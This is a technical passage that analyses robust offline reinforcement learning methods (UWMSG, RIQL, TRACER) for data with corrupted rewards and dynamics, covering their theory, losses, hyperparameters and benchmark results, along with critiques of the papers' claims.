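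The parameter $\mu$ corresponds to $1/\alpha$ in the theory, so it should rise with the cumulative corruption $\zeta$. On HalfCheetah, the chosen values of $\mu$ follow the same order as the estimated corruption levels. On Walker2d, however, the random-reward setting has by far the largest $\zeta$ but the smallest $\mu$.

The estimates of $\zeta$ are rough, which may explain part of this. Ye and colleagues multiply the number of altered transitions by the corruption scale. For random reward corruption on HalfCheetah, altering 20 percent of about a million transitions at a scale of 30 gives a $\zeta$ of roughly 6 million. They acknowledge that this approximation may not hold for rewards. It also counts one unit of reward the same as one standard deviation of a state coordinate, although the two can shift a Bellman target by very different amounts.

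### From the uncertainty ratio to a standard deviation

Ye and colleagues justify the use of disagreement in two steps, both for linear Q-functions. They first relate the uncertainty ratio to

$$u(x)=\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x},$$

where $x$ is the feature vector of a state-action pair and $\Lambda=\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$, without weights. The ratio never exceeds $u$. It comes close if the function class is broad enough to contain two functions that differ in the direction $\Lambda^{-1}x$, and if $\lambda$ is small compared with their total squared difference on the dataset.

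That second condition is doubtful for rare records, which matter most. The theorem sets $\lambda$ to the logarithm of a covering number. Suppose $\lambda=10$. A record that is the only one in its direction has $u=1$, but its uncertainty ratio is at most $1/\sqrt{10+1}\approx0.30$ because all predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the approximation is poor. For a direction with 1,000 records, the ratio can reach 0.0315, compared with $u=0.0316$, so the approximation is good for common records.

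The next step connects $u$ to a standard deviation. Suppose each target contains independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The coefficients from least squares then have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, and the prediction at $x$ has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(x^\top\hat w)=x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x=u(x)^2.$$

For example, with 25 records of a single state-action pair, $u$ is 0.2, which is also the standard deviation of the average of 25 such noisy targets.

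This is the variation that fresh noise in the targets would cause. A bootstrap imitates it by training each network on a different random resample of the data. Ye and colleagues call their measure "bootstrapped uncertainty" but describe no resampling. They follow MSG, in which Ghasemipour and colleagues trained all the networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Linear models trained this way, with enough data and common targets, would all converge to the same solution, so their disagreement would be zero even though $u$ was not.

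Large neural networks usually keep some of their initial differences where data are sparse, so their disagreement may still rise in roughly the right places, but the derivation doesn't establish this. The derivation also covers only the first round of CR-PEVI's weight iteration, in which every $\sigma$ equals 1. Ye and colleagues found the full iteration cumbersome to combine with an ensemble, so they compute the weights in a single pass.

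MSG's separate targets pass disagreement about the next state back to the current transition, another effect that the theoretical ratio leaves out. This could usefully lower the weight of a transition with a false next state in an unfamiliar region, but it could also lower the weight of a correct transition because something several steps later is uncertain. A false reward doesn't directly add disagreement, since it shifts all ten targets by the same amount.

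### The original experiment

Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG in the same twelve settings in which SAC-N and EDAC mostly failed. These settings covered three robots, with random or adversarial corruption of either the rewards or the next states. They trained each method for three million updates with each of ten random seeds.

UWMSG's average return was 2,212.8, 104 percent higher than MSG's 1,083.6. The table shows the mean return and its standard deviation across seeds. The last column is the gain divided by its standard error, which is calculated from those standard deviations. Values below about 2 could be due to chance.

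| Robot and corruption | UWMSG | MSG | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random reward | 7,300 ± 169 | 4,340 ± 3,959 | 2,960 | 2.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random dynamics | 1,425 ± 1,660 | 213 ± 793 | 1,212 | 2.1 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial reward | 1,017 ± 504 | 243 ± 339 | 774 | 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial dynamics | 4,144 ± 1,438 | −87 ± 1,056 | 4,232 | 7.5 |
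| Walker2d, random reward | 2,190 ± 603 | 539 ± 535 | 1,651 | 6.5 |
| Walker2d, random dynamics | 2,279 ± 706 | 2,123 ± 822 | 156 | 0.5 |
| Walker2d, adversarial reward | 1,433 ± 592 | 606 ± 311 | 828 | 3.9 |
| Walker2d, adversarial dynamics | 946 ± 300 | 506 ± 176 | 440 | 4.0 |
| Hopper, random reward | 2,021 ± 889 | 1,600 ± 815 | 422 | 1.1 |
| Hopper, random dynamics | 2,116 ± 619 | 1,553 ± 533 | 564 | 2.2 |
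| Hopper, adversarial reward | 751 ± 73 | 651 ± 58 | 100 | 3.4 |
| Hopper, adversarial dynamics | 931 ± 228 | 718 ± 204 | 214 | 2.2 |

UWMSG has the higher mean in all twelve settings, which is hard to attribute to chance. But in six of them, the gain is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. There is no clear evidence of a gain for random dynamics on Walker2d or random rewards on Hopper.

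The 104 percent figure also depends heavily on HalfCheetah, where returns are larger. Two HalfCheetah settings, random rewards and adversarial dynamics, contribute 53 percent of the total gain. Averaged over the four kinds of corruption, UWMSG's return is 195 percent higher than MSG's on HalfCheetah, 81 percent higher on Walker2d and 29 percent higher on Hopper. When the returns are normalized with D4RL's reference returns to put the robots on a common scale, UWMSG averages about 38 and MSG about 23, an improvement of 67 percent.

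UWMSG's large gain over MSG on HalfCheetah with random rewards is mostly in reliability. MSG's standard deviation there is almost as large as its mean, so it probably learned well with some seeds and failed with others, while UWMSG succeeded consistently. SAC-N and EDAC also succeeded consistently without weighting transitions, so the weights aren't necessary in this setting.

The gains don't clearly depend on which element was corrupted. If UWMSG detected bad transitions mainly through differing targets, the weights should help most when the next states are false, as in dynamics corruption. That was true on HalfCheetah, where the largest gain came with adversarial dynamics corruption, but not on Walker2d, where the weights roughly tripled the average return under reward corruption and raised it by only 23 percent under dynamics corruption.

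### Low returns and weak comparisons

Where MSG fails, UWMSG can outperform it and still perform poorly. On HalfCheetah, UWMSG's returns correspond to normalized scores of only 14 under random dynamics corruption and 10 under adversarial reward corruption. On Hopper, it scores 24 under adversarial reward corruption and 29 under adversarial dynamics corruption, and on Walker2d it scores 21 under adversarial dynamics corruption.

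Ye and colleagues didn't test behavior cloning, which these corruptions can't affect. It scored 29.8 on Hopper medium-replay and 21.8 on Walker2d medium-replay in the clean-data results by Tarasov and colleagues. The implementations differ, but copying the recorded actions would probably have done about as well as UWMSG in those three settings, or slightly better.

The MSG baseline may also have been weak. The loss that Ye and colleagues describe omits the CQL-style term that MSG can need on Hopper and Walker2d. They also used EDAC instead of MSG to construct the adversarial next states for Hopper, because MSG did much worse there on clean data. Adding weights to a stronger version of MSG might help less.

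The tuning also favours UWMSG, because its $\mu$ was chosen from five values, while MSG had none to choose from. If all five were equally good and the choice used the same ten seeds as the final results, picking the best of five independent averages would inflate the reported mean by about 0.37 times the standard deviation across seeds. For random dynamics on HalfCheetah, that is about 600 of the 1,212 points gained. Ye and colleagues don't state which seeds they used for tuning, so the actual inflation could be zero. Either way, it couldn't account for the largest gains.

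For Hopper, EDAC's return is 5.9 ± 1.2 under both random and adversarial dynamics corruption, and SAC-N's is 3.9 ± 2.2 under both. Separate experiments on different data would be unlikely to produce the same means and standard deviations to one decimal place for both methods, so one pair of entries may be a copying error. Correcting it wouldn't affect the comparison with MSG and would probably change little else, since both methods also collapse under dynamics corruption on the other robots.

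### Varying the corruption rate

In another test with five seeds, Ye and colleagues varied the corruption rate and kept each corruption scale fixed. UWMSG's performance declined gradually as the rate rose. They consider this consistent with their theorem, in which the bound on the loss grows with $\zeta$, but almost any method would get worse as more of its data was corrupted.

The UWMSG paper also concludes that dynamics corruption is harder to handle, because performance dropped further at a smaller $\zeta$. That comparison relies on the same rough estimate of $\zeta$ as before. A next state that is wrong by half a standard deviation counts as 0.5, but it can change a target by much more than 0.5 when state values are in the hundreds. The low returns of most methods under dynamics corruption are better evidence for the conclusion.

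The learning curves show a clearer benefit. UWMSG remained stable throughout training, without the late collapses of EDAC and SAC-N.

Ye and colleagues reported no experiments that varied $\mu$, $M$ or the number of networks while holding everything else fixed. They also didn't compare their weights with the same weights shuffled at random among the transitions. That comparison would show whether UWMSG improves performance because it specifically reduces the influence of corrupted transitions, or because uneven weights stabilize training for some other reason.

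## How RIQL uses a quantile of the ensemble

UWMSG gives uncertain transitions less weight when it fits the Q-function. Robust IQL (RIQL), which Yang and colleagues proposed with the corruption benchmark, uses its ensemble later, when it estimates state values and imitates recorded actions. They built on IQL because it had withstood corruption better than the other methods they tested. They replaced the smaller of IQL's two Q-values with a quantile of a slightly larger ensemble, trained the Q-networks with a loss that limits the effect of outliers, and normalized the observations.

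### From several predictions to one value

RIQL has $N$ Q-networks, one value network $V$ and one policy. A training step runs as follows.

1. Draw 256 transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the dataset.
2. Evaluate all the Q-networks at each recorded pair $(s,a)$, sort their predictions, and read off the $\alpha$-quantile, $Q_\alpha(s,a)$.
3. Move $V(s)$ towards an expectile of these quantile values, with $\tau=0.7$.
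4. Form one target, $y=r+\gamma V(s')$, and move every Q-network towards it.
5. Adjust the policy to increase $e^{\beta(Q_\alpha(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)$, with $\beta=3$.

The quantile level $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in SAC or in the theory of weighting. It corresponds to position $1+\alpha(N-1)$ in the sorted list. If that position falls between two predictions, RIQL interpolates linearly.

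Suppose the predictions of five networks average 50 for each of two recorded transitions. The five predictions are close together for one transition and widely spread for the other.

| $\alpha$ | Position | Predictions 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 | Predictions 30, 44, 50, 58, 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 50 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50 | 50 |

With two networks, the formula becomes $(1-\alpha)\min(Q_1,Q_2)+\alpha\max(Q_1,Q_2)$. At $\alpha=0$ this is the familiar minimum, so IQL's rule is a special case.

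A low quantile behaves much like an LCB, as the minimum does in SAC-N. If the predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected penalty with five networks is $1.16\sigma$ at $\alpha=0$, $0.90\sigma$ at 0.1, $0.50\sigma$ at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. IQL's minimum of two has an expected penalty of $0.56\sigma$. Five networks at $\alpha=0.25$ are slightly less pessimistic than IQL on average, and their result varies less, with a standard deviation of $0.56\sigma$ compared with $0.83\sigma$ for the minimum of two.

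A quantile can also be unaffected by a very inaccurate prediction from a single network. If the lowest prediction in the example drops from 30 to −100, the quantile at $\alpha=0.25$ stays at 44. At $\alpha=0.1$ it drops from 35.6 to −42.4, because the lowest prediction still has 60 percent of the weight.

All of RIQL's Q-networks share one target, so their disagreement about the next state does not pass back to the current transition, unlike in MSG and UWMSG. The spread of their Q-values at a transition depends on how differently they fit that transition and its neighbours.

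### Lower values and less imitation

A low quantile makes RIQL underestimate the values of uncertain transitions. At $\alpha=0.25$, the regression for $V$ uses 44 instead of 50 for the second transition in the example. This lowers the value of that transition's state and, through the targets, the values of earlier states. The penalty therefore enters every backup, as it does in IQL, where it made values fall without limit under dynamics corruption. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 removes the penalty on average.

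The same quantile affects how strongly the policy copies a recorded action. If $V(s)$ stays fixed, a penalty of $p$ multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-3p}$, so a penalty of 0.5 leaves 22 percent of the weight and a penalty of 1 leaves 5 percent. But $V(s)$ is also built from quantile values, so if all the recorded actions in similar states have the same penalty, $V(s)$ falls too and the weights hardly change. An action loses weight only if the networks disagree about it more than about its alternatives.

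EDAC and MSG penalize the policy's own actions to keep the policy away from actions that are not in the dataset. RIQL doesn't need a penalty for that because, like IQL, it trains only on recorded actions. It instead penalizes data in the dataset, since some of it may be corrupted. Yang and colleagues call this an essential difference.

Penalizing disagreement on recorded transitions needs a different justification from penalizing it on actions absent from the data. An absent action is uncertain because no data constrain its value, whereas a recorded transition may be uncertain because it is false or merely because it is rare. Yang and colleagues measured larger penalties on corrupted transitions than on clean ones, but RIQL would also penalize a correct record of an unusual and excellent action.

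Corruption in the data can still affect the policy. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, trained IQL and RIQL on randomly corrupted Hopper data and measured the kurtosis of the policies. RIQL's policies had heavier tails than IQL's, so they gave small probabilities to more extreme actions. This has little effect in the benchmark, where the policy always takes its most probable action, but it matters more if the agent continues to learn online and samples those extreme actions while exploring.

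### The Huber loss and normalization

The quantile does nothing to stop a false target from distorting all the Q-networks together. RIQL leaves that to the Huber loss, which replaces IQL's squared error. For an error $x=y-Q_i(s,a)$ and a threshold $\delta$,

$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x|\le\delta,\\ |x|-\delta/2 & \text{if } |x|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

Beyond the threshold, the loss has a constant slope, so a target that is wrong by 1,000 pulls on the prediction no harder than one that is wrong by 10. In the earlier example, one false target of 20 among ten lowered the squared-error prediction from 50 to 47. The Huber loss gives 48.9 with $\delta=10$ and 49.9 with $\delta=1$.

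Yang and colleagues chose this loss because dynamics corruption gives the targets heavy tails, and adding it to IQL clearly improved returns under that corruption. They also proved that, with heavy-tailed noise, the estimated values converge to the correct targets as the dataset grows if $V$ stays fixed. The proof treats the Q-function as a lookup table and assumes that the noise has zero mean. Corruption may violate this last assumption because false next states may lower the targets systematically, and the theorem does not cover such bias.

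The Huber loss can give a poor estimate of the mean when outcomes really are random. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its mean reward is 10, but with $\delta=1$ the best fit to the rewards is 0.11, because the loss treats the rare reward as an outlier. The simulated robot tasks hardly test this, because the same action in the same state always has the same result, but medical or commercial logs might.

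Normalization subtracts the mean from each coordinate of the state and divides by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from all states and next states together, since corruption can alter states and next states separately. Earlier work found that normalization made little difference in offline learning, but it improved IQL in most of the corrupted settings they tested. They suggest that it keeps coordinates with large values from dominating.

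The changes add little computation. On Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 9.2 seconds with RIQL, 8.7 with IQL and 14.1 with EDAC.

### Which component matters most

To measure each component's contribution, Yang and colleagues removed one at a time and trained on Walker2d and Hopper medium-replay data with all four elements corrupted at a rate of 0.2. Every removal lowered the average result. Removing the Huber loss lowered it most, which they attribute to dynamics corruption.

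The version "without the quantile" used the minimum of two networks, as IQL does. The experiment therefore shows that the quantile improves on IQL's form of pessimism, but not how RIQL would perform with no pessimism at all. It also doesn't show how the quantile would perform alone, because both versions kept RIQL's other two components.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with only one element corrupted at a time. Normalization helped with all four. The Huber loss helped more with corrupted rewards and next states, and the quantile more with corrupted observations and actions. This is a little unexpected, since they introduced the quantile partly because the minimum was unstable under dynamics corruption. Perhaps the Huber loss already limits extreme targets enough to keep the minimum of two stable.

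### Settings for each robot and corruption

Yang and colleagues chose the settings for RIQL's benchmark results separately for each robot and type of corruption. They searched ensemble sizes $N$ of 3 and 5, quantiles $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and Huber parameters $\delta$ of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3. Each cell below lists $N$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ in that order.

| Robot and corrupted element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
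|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, observation | 5, 0.1, 0.1 | 5, 0.1, 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, action | 3, 0.25, 0.5 | 5, 0.1, 1 |
| HalfCheetah, reward | 5, 0.25, 3 | 5, 0.1, 1 |
| HalfCheetah, dynamics | 5, 0.25, 3 | 5, 0.1, 1 |
| Walker2d, observation | 5, 0.25, 0.1 | 5, 0.25, 1 |
| Walker2d, action | 5, 0.1, 0.5 | 5, 0.1, 1 |
| Walker2d, reward | 5, 0.1, 3 | 5, 0.1, 3 |
| Walker2d, dynamics | 3, 0.25, 1 | 5, 0.25, 1 |
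| Hopper, observation | 3, 0.25, 0.1 | 5, 0.25, 1 |
| Hopper, action | 5, 0.25, 0.1 | 5, 0.25, 1 |
| Hopper, reward | 3, 0.25, 1 | 5, 0.25, 0.1 |
| Hopper, dynamics | 5, 0.5, 1 | 5, 0.5, 1 |

An ensemble of five networks performed best in 20 of the 24 settings, but the best quantile varied more. For Hopper with corrupted dynamics, it was the median, which carries no penalty on average. This agrees with the earlier finding that IQL did better there with a single Q-network than with the minimum of two. In AntMaze, Yang and colleagues chose the median in 8 of 16 settings and never chose a quantile as low as 0.1. Part of RIQL's success therefore comes from removing pessimism where it hurts performance.

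The published values of $\delta$ are hard to interpret. By the formula, a small $\delta$ makes the loss close to the absolute error. But in their parameter study, Yang and colleagues describe the opposite, and they found that RIQL with $\delta=0.1$ performed most like IQL, which uses the squared error. This would make sense if, contrary to the formula, their code turned a larger $\delta$ into a lower threshold. The separate team behind TRACER, Yang and colleagues (2024), interprets a small $\delta$ in line with the formula. Anyone who copies a value from either paper should first check how the code uses it.

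### Using RIQL when the corruption is unknown

Someone with a faulty log usually doesn't know which column is wrong, so they can't tell which row of the table to use. They also can't try all 24 combinations of settings and keep the best policy, because that requires testing policies in the environment.

In Yang and colleagues' tests with mixed corruption at a rate of 0.2, five networks with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=1$ gave the best or nearly the best results on Hopper and Walker2d. These values are a starting point, but they match only 4 of the 24 tuned settings in the table. If only the dynamics are corrupted, Yang and colleagues advise a higher quantile, such as 0.25, to avoid excessive pessimism. They did not report how much performance the single combination would lose across the whole benchmark.

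A poorly chosen Huber threshold could lower performance substantially. In the TRACER experiments, which use the same loss in a different method, changing the threshold from 1 to 0.01 raised the score on Hopper with adversarial rewards from 51.3 to 82.2, averaged over two training runs. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that no single threshold worked best across its tasks. In its experiments, the choice mattered on one walking-robot dataset but hardly at all on a four-legged-robot dataset.

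As with UWMSG, the search may also have inflated the reported scores. With 24 equally good combinations and the same four seeds for tuning and testing, the best average would exceed the true one by almost one standard deviation across seeds. Yang and colleagues kept IQL's $\tau$ and $\beta$ fixed, so IQL had no comparable advantage. Such inflation couldn't explain a gain as large as the one from 1.3 to 51.5 on Hopper with random dynamics corruption, but it could explain some of the small gains.

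Xu and Chen independently reran RIQL and IQL with the settings in RIQL's public code, on corrupted observations and on a mixture of corrupted observations, actions and rewards. RIQL averaged 34.0 under random corruption, compared with 34.5 for IQL, and 38.2 under adversarial corruption, compared with 22.5. They used three seeds and left out dynamics corruption, where RIQL has its largest advantage, so the near-tie under random corruption does not contradict the original results. But it suggests that RIQL may improve little on IQL when the data contain random errors mainly in the observations.

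Some choices can be made without access to the environment. Yang and colleagues found that RIQL was more stable and depended less on tuning with a Gaussian policy than with the deterministic policy used in their main results, although the deterministic policy could do better at higher corruption rates. A user could also calculate the kurtosis of the Bellman targets during training. Dynamics corruption raises kurtosis, so a high value would be a reason to raise $\alpha$. However, Yang and colleagues did not test kurtosis as a way to choose settings, and other features of a dataset might also produce heavy tails.

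## How TRACER infers action values from corrupted data

TRACER, by Yang and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China, keeps RIQL's weighted imitation, Huber loss and quantile across networks, but each network predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single number for each action value. TRACER also adds networks that predict the recorded state, action and reward, and it gives some losses less weight where the predicted distribution is wide. Yang and colleagues present this as Bayesian inference about the action values. They reason that corrupting any element of the data makes the action value uncertain, and that every element can serve as evidence about the action value because the two are correlated.

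### Posteriors and the evidence lower bound

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity $h$, and a *likelihood*, the probability of the data $x$ for each possible $h$. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the *posterior* $p(h\mid x)$, the distribution over $h$ after seeing the data. Suppose an action's value is either high or low with equal probability, and a record has a probability of 0.8 if the value is high and 0.2 if it is low. The record's overall probability is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$, so the posterior probability of a high value is $0.5\times0.8/0.5=0.8$.

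With neural networks, the rescaling step requires an integral that nobody can compute. *Variational inference* avoids it by choosing a simple family of distributions $q(h)$ and searching for the member closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the *KL divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q-\log p]$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The posterior is still unknown, but for every $q$

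$$\log p(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x,h)-\log q(h)\right]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(h)\,\|\,p(h\mid x)\right).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO contains only quantities we can calculate. In the example, a $q$ of 50/50 has an ELBO of −0.916 and a divergence of 0.223. The exact posterior has an ELBO of −0.693, which is $\log 0.5$, and a divergence of zero.

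The ELBO also equals $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x\mid h)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(h)\,\|\,p(h))$, which is the form of TRACER's losses. The first term rewards a $q$ that explains the data, and the second penalizes a $q$ that differs from the prior.

### A distribution of returns as a list of quantiles

TRACER's networks learn distributions of returns, which keep the spread caused by random outcomes even as records accumulate, while a posterior over an expected value would narrow. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) presents a more conventional Bayesian method, SOReL, which learns a posterior over the environment's dynamics and uses that uncertainty to estimate a policy's value.

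A network can represent a distribution of returns by its quantiles. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the return falls below with probability $\tau$. TRACER's networks take $\tau$ as an extra input, so a single network can output any quantile. During training, TRACER draws $N=32$ random levels between 0 and 1 for every transition and computes one value for each, $D^{\tau_1},\dots,D^{\tau_{32}}$.

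These levels describe the spread of returns within one network. TRACER also uses RIQL's quantile level $\alpha$, which describes the spread between networks. It trains $K=5$ networks and, for each level $\tau$, takes the $\alpha$-quantile of their five predictions, normally with $\alpha=0.25$.

In the equations, each network computes $D_\theta(s,a,r)$, which takes the recorded reward as an input, although a Q-function normally depends only on the state and action. The description of the implementation doesn't quite match the equations, because it follows a design for tasks with a short list of actions, in which the network takes only the state as input and has one output per action. That design can't represent continuous torques.

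### Predicting each element of the record

TRACER's *observation model* consists of three networks. The first predicts the action from the action value, state, reward and next state. The second predicts the reward from the action value, state and action, and the third predicts the state from the action value, action and reward. Each outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution.

For the action, the theoretical loss is

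$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\varphi(a\mid D,s,r,s')\,\|\,\pi_{\mathcal B}(a\mid s)\right)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat a\sim p_\varphi}\left[\log p_\theta(D\mid s,\hat a,r)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ is the distribution of actions in the corrupted dataset and $\hat a$ is a prediction of the action. The losses for rewards and states have the same structure.

This is a negative ELBO in which the action is the hidden variable and the action value $D$ is the data. Yang and colleagues instead describe the recorded elements as the observations and a posterior over action values as the aim. No term compares the distribution of $D$ with a prior, so the loss does not pull implausible action values towards plausible ones, as a loss for inferring a posterior over action values would. The formula is a valid bound on the probability of $D$, but it does not give the posterior that the paper describes.

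The first part of the loss can't be computed as it stands, because it requires a formula for $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ and the dataset supplies only samples. Yang and colleagues therefore swap the two distributions inside the divergence. They justify this by generalized variational inference, a framework that permits other divergences than the standard one. After the swap, only the average log-probability of the recorded actions depends on the observation network, and the dataset is enough to estimate that. For Gaussian predictions with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, the three first parts together become

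$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x\in\{s,a,r\}}(\mu_x-x)^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}(\mu_x-x)+\log|\Sigma_x|\Big].$$

The network learns to predict the recorded elements in the ordinary way. Predicting a wider spread reduces the penalty for an error, but the logarithmic term in the loss increases with the spread.

The second part of the theoretical loss asks $D$ to remain probable when a prediction replaces one recorded element. In practice, TRACER penalizes the change in the action value after each replacement:

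$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(\hat s,a,r)\big)+\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(s,\hat a,r)\big)+\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(s,a,\hat r)\big)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the Huber loss, summed over the 32 quantile levels. The Huber loss also replaces the squared errors in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}$, because corruption can produce heavy-tailed targets. A coefficient balances the two losses and rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, although the paper calls this a decay.

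An action value, a reward and a few torques are hardly enough to determine all of a robot's joint angles and speeds, so the predicted state $\hat s$ may be far from the recorded one. But the network that predicts $\hat s$ also takes $D$ as input, so $\hat s$ should at least be a state where such an action value is plausible.

### The Bellman targets and the policy

The losses described so far contain no information about later rewards. That comes from the *temporal-difference loss*, which compares each predicted quantile with a Bellman target:

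$$\delta=r+\gamma Z^{\tau'}(s')-D^{\tau}_{\theta}(s,a,r),\qquad \text{loss}=\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}\right|\,\ell_\kappa(\delta).$$

Here $Z^{\tau'}(s')$ is a quantile of the value distribution for the next state, at a separately drawn level $\tau'$, and $\ell_\kappa$ is the Huber loss with threshold $\kappa$. The factor in front makes the prediction converge to the right quantile. For $\tau=0.9$, the loss weights a target above the prediction nine times as heavily as one equally far below it. When $\kappa$ is small, the prediction therefore converges to a point where about a tenth of the targets lie above it.

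TRACER uses the value distribution $Z$ where IQL uses $V$. At each quantile level $\tau$, it moves $Z^\tau(s)$ towards an expectile of the corresponding quantiles for recorded actions. Suppose two actions are equally common, and one always returns 50 and the other 40. Every quantile is then 50 for the first action and 40 for the second, so with an expectile level of 0.7, every quantile of $Z$ is 47. $Z$ therefore behaves like IQL's single value, in that the difference between the two actions adds no spread to it. Any spread in $Z$ comes from other sources.

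TRACER has no network that predicts the next state, so Xu and Chen are mistaken when they describe it as learning a dynamics model and looking for transitions that contradict it. Yang and colleagues considered treating next states as observations too, but the action-value model would then have needed the following action, reward and state among its inputs. They learn $Z$ instead, which passes on information from the next state through the Bellman target. A corrupted next state enters TRACER's target exactly as it enters RIQL's, and only the Huber loss, the quantile across networks and the smoothing effect of the other losses limit the damage.

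TRACER trains its policy by the same weighted imitation as IQL and RIQL, with $Q_\alpha(s,a)-V(s)$ in the exponent of the weight. Yang and colleagues define both $Q$ and $V$ as the sum of the 32 quantile values, but they probably mean the average, which is the expected return. The sum would multiply every advantage by 32. With $\beta=3$, an action better than average by 0.1 would then get a weight of about 15,000 instead of 1.35.

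If the networks really use the recorded reward as an input, false rewards could reach the policy more directly than in RIQL. When a Q-function takes only the state and action, correct rewards nearby limit the effect of a false one. A function that also takes the reward can fit a false reward of 30 separately and assign that one recorded action a very high value. TRACER scores well on Walker2d and Hopper with randomly corrupted rewards, so its values probably don't depend heavily on the recorded reward. The second loss may help, because it penalizes a value that changes when a predicted reward replaces the recorded one.

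### The entropy weight

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a density $p$, it is $H=-\int p\log p$. Yang and colleagues expect corrupted data to produce action-value distributions with higher entropy, which they also checked on labelled data. They multiply some of the losses for a transition by

$$\frac{1}{e^{H}}.$$

TRACER uses an exponential weight because it amplifies the difference in entropy between corrupted and clean data. It applies this weight to only some of its losses.

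| Loss | What it does | Multiplied by $1/e^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}$ | Trains the observation model to predict the recorded state, action and reward | Yes |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}$ | Keeps the action value stable when a prediction replaces one element | Yes |
| Temporal-difference loss | Fits the action-value distribution to the Bellman target | No |
| Value loss | Fits $Z$ to an expectile of the action values | No |
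| Policy loss | Copies recorded actions, with more weight on better ones | No |

UWMSG gives uncertain transitions less weight in the Bellman regression, but TRACER gives every transition full weight there, so a transition with a false reward or next state affects the action values as much as a correct one. TRACER's entropy weight only reduces how much that transition contributes to the observation model and to the stability of the values.

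To estimate $H$, TRACER sorts the levels and the predicted values. Let $g_n$ be the gap between neighbouring levels (averaged over two adjacent gaps), and let $D_n-D_{n-1}$ be the gap between neighbouring values. The formula is

$$H=-\sum_n g_n\,(D_n-D_{n-1})\,\log g_n.$$

With $N$ equally spaced levels, every $g_n$ is $1/N$, and the sum collapses to

$$H=\frac{\log N}{N}\,\left(D_N-D_1\right).$$

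For $N=32$, that is 0.108 times the distance between the highest and lowest predicted values. The values in between have no effect. TRACER draws its levels at random, so the factor varies slightly between draws, but $H$ remains a weighted sum of the gaps, so it doubles when all the gaps double.

The standard estimate behaves differently. The probability between two neighbouring quantiles is $g_n$, and the density there is $g_n/(D_n-D_{n-1})$. Inserting this density into the definition gives

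$$H_{\text{standard}}=\sum_n g_n\log\frac{D_n-D_{n-1}}{g_n},$$

which rises by only $\log 2=0.69$ when all the gaps double. Yang and colleagues' derivation reaches the right general form, a sum of density times width times log density. It then inserts the probability gap $g_n$ where the density belongs.

The table compares a narrow distribution, with values from 49 to 51, and a wide one, with values from 30 to 70. Each has 32 evenly spaced values.

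| | Narrow (range 2) | Wide (range 40) | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER's $H$ | 0.22 | 4.33 | |
| Weight $1/e^H$ | 0.81 | 0.013 | 61 |
| Weight after dividing $H$ by a mean value of 50 | 0.996 | 0.917 | 1.09 |
| Standard entropy | 0.69 | 3.69 | |
| Weight from standard entropy | 0.50 | 0.025 | 20 |

With the standard entropy, the weight is one divided by the range, so a distribution 20 times as wide always gets a twentieth of the weight. TRACER's weight falls exponentially with the range, so the relative weights depend on the units of reward. If all values were ten times as large, the wide distribution's weight would be about $10^{-19}$. If they were a tenth as large, the two weights would be 0.98 and 0.65. One practical advantage of TRACER's formula is that its $H$ is never negative, so no weight exceeds 1, whereas the standard weight grows without limit as a distribution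 narrows.

The third line of the table matters because Yang and colleagues divide $H$ by the mean of the predicted values in the batch. This removes the dependence on units but also makes the weights nearly equal unless the range is comparable to the mean value. It can also reverse their order. With a mean of −50, the wide distribution would get a weight of 1.09 and the narrow one 1.004. This could happen in the benchmark, because Bellman backups on corrupted dynamics drove IQL's values far below zero.

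Yang and colleagues plot average entropies between about 5 and 15 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. If these values were taken before the division, they correspond to ranges of roughly 46 to 138, and the weights depend mainly on how those ranges compare with the mean value. If they were taken after the division, the weights are below 0.01, and the weighted losses would influence the action-value networks far less than the unweighted temporal-difference loss does.

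The entropy responds to conflicting data, whatever its scale. In a deterministic robot task, each recorded action has a single return, so with exact learning the distribution $D$ would shrink to a point. A wide distribution therefore indicates that the network is trained on different targets for transitions it can't distinguish, which corruption can cause. In an environment with randomness, correct records would also have high entropy, so TRACER would reduce their weight too.

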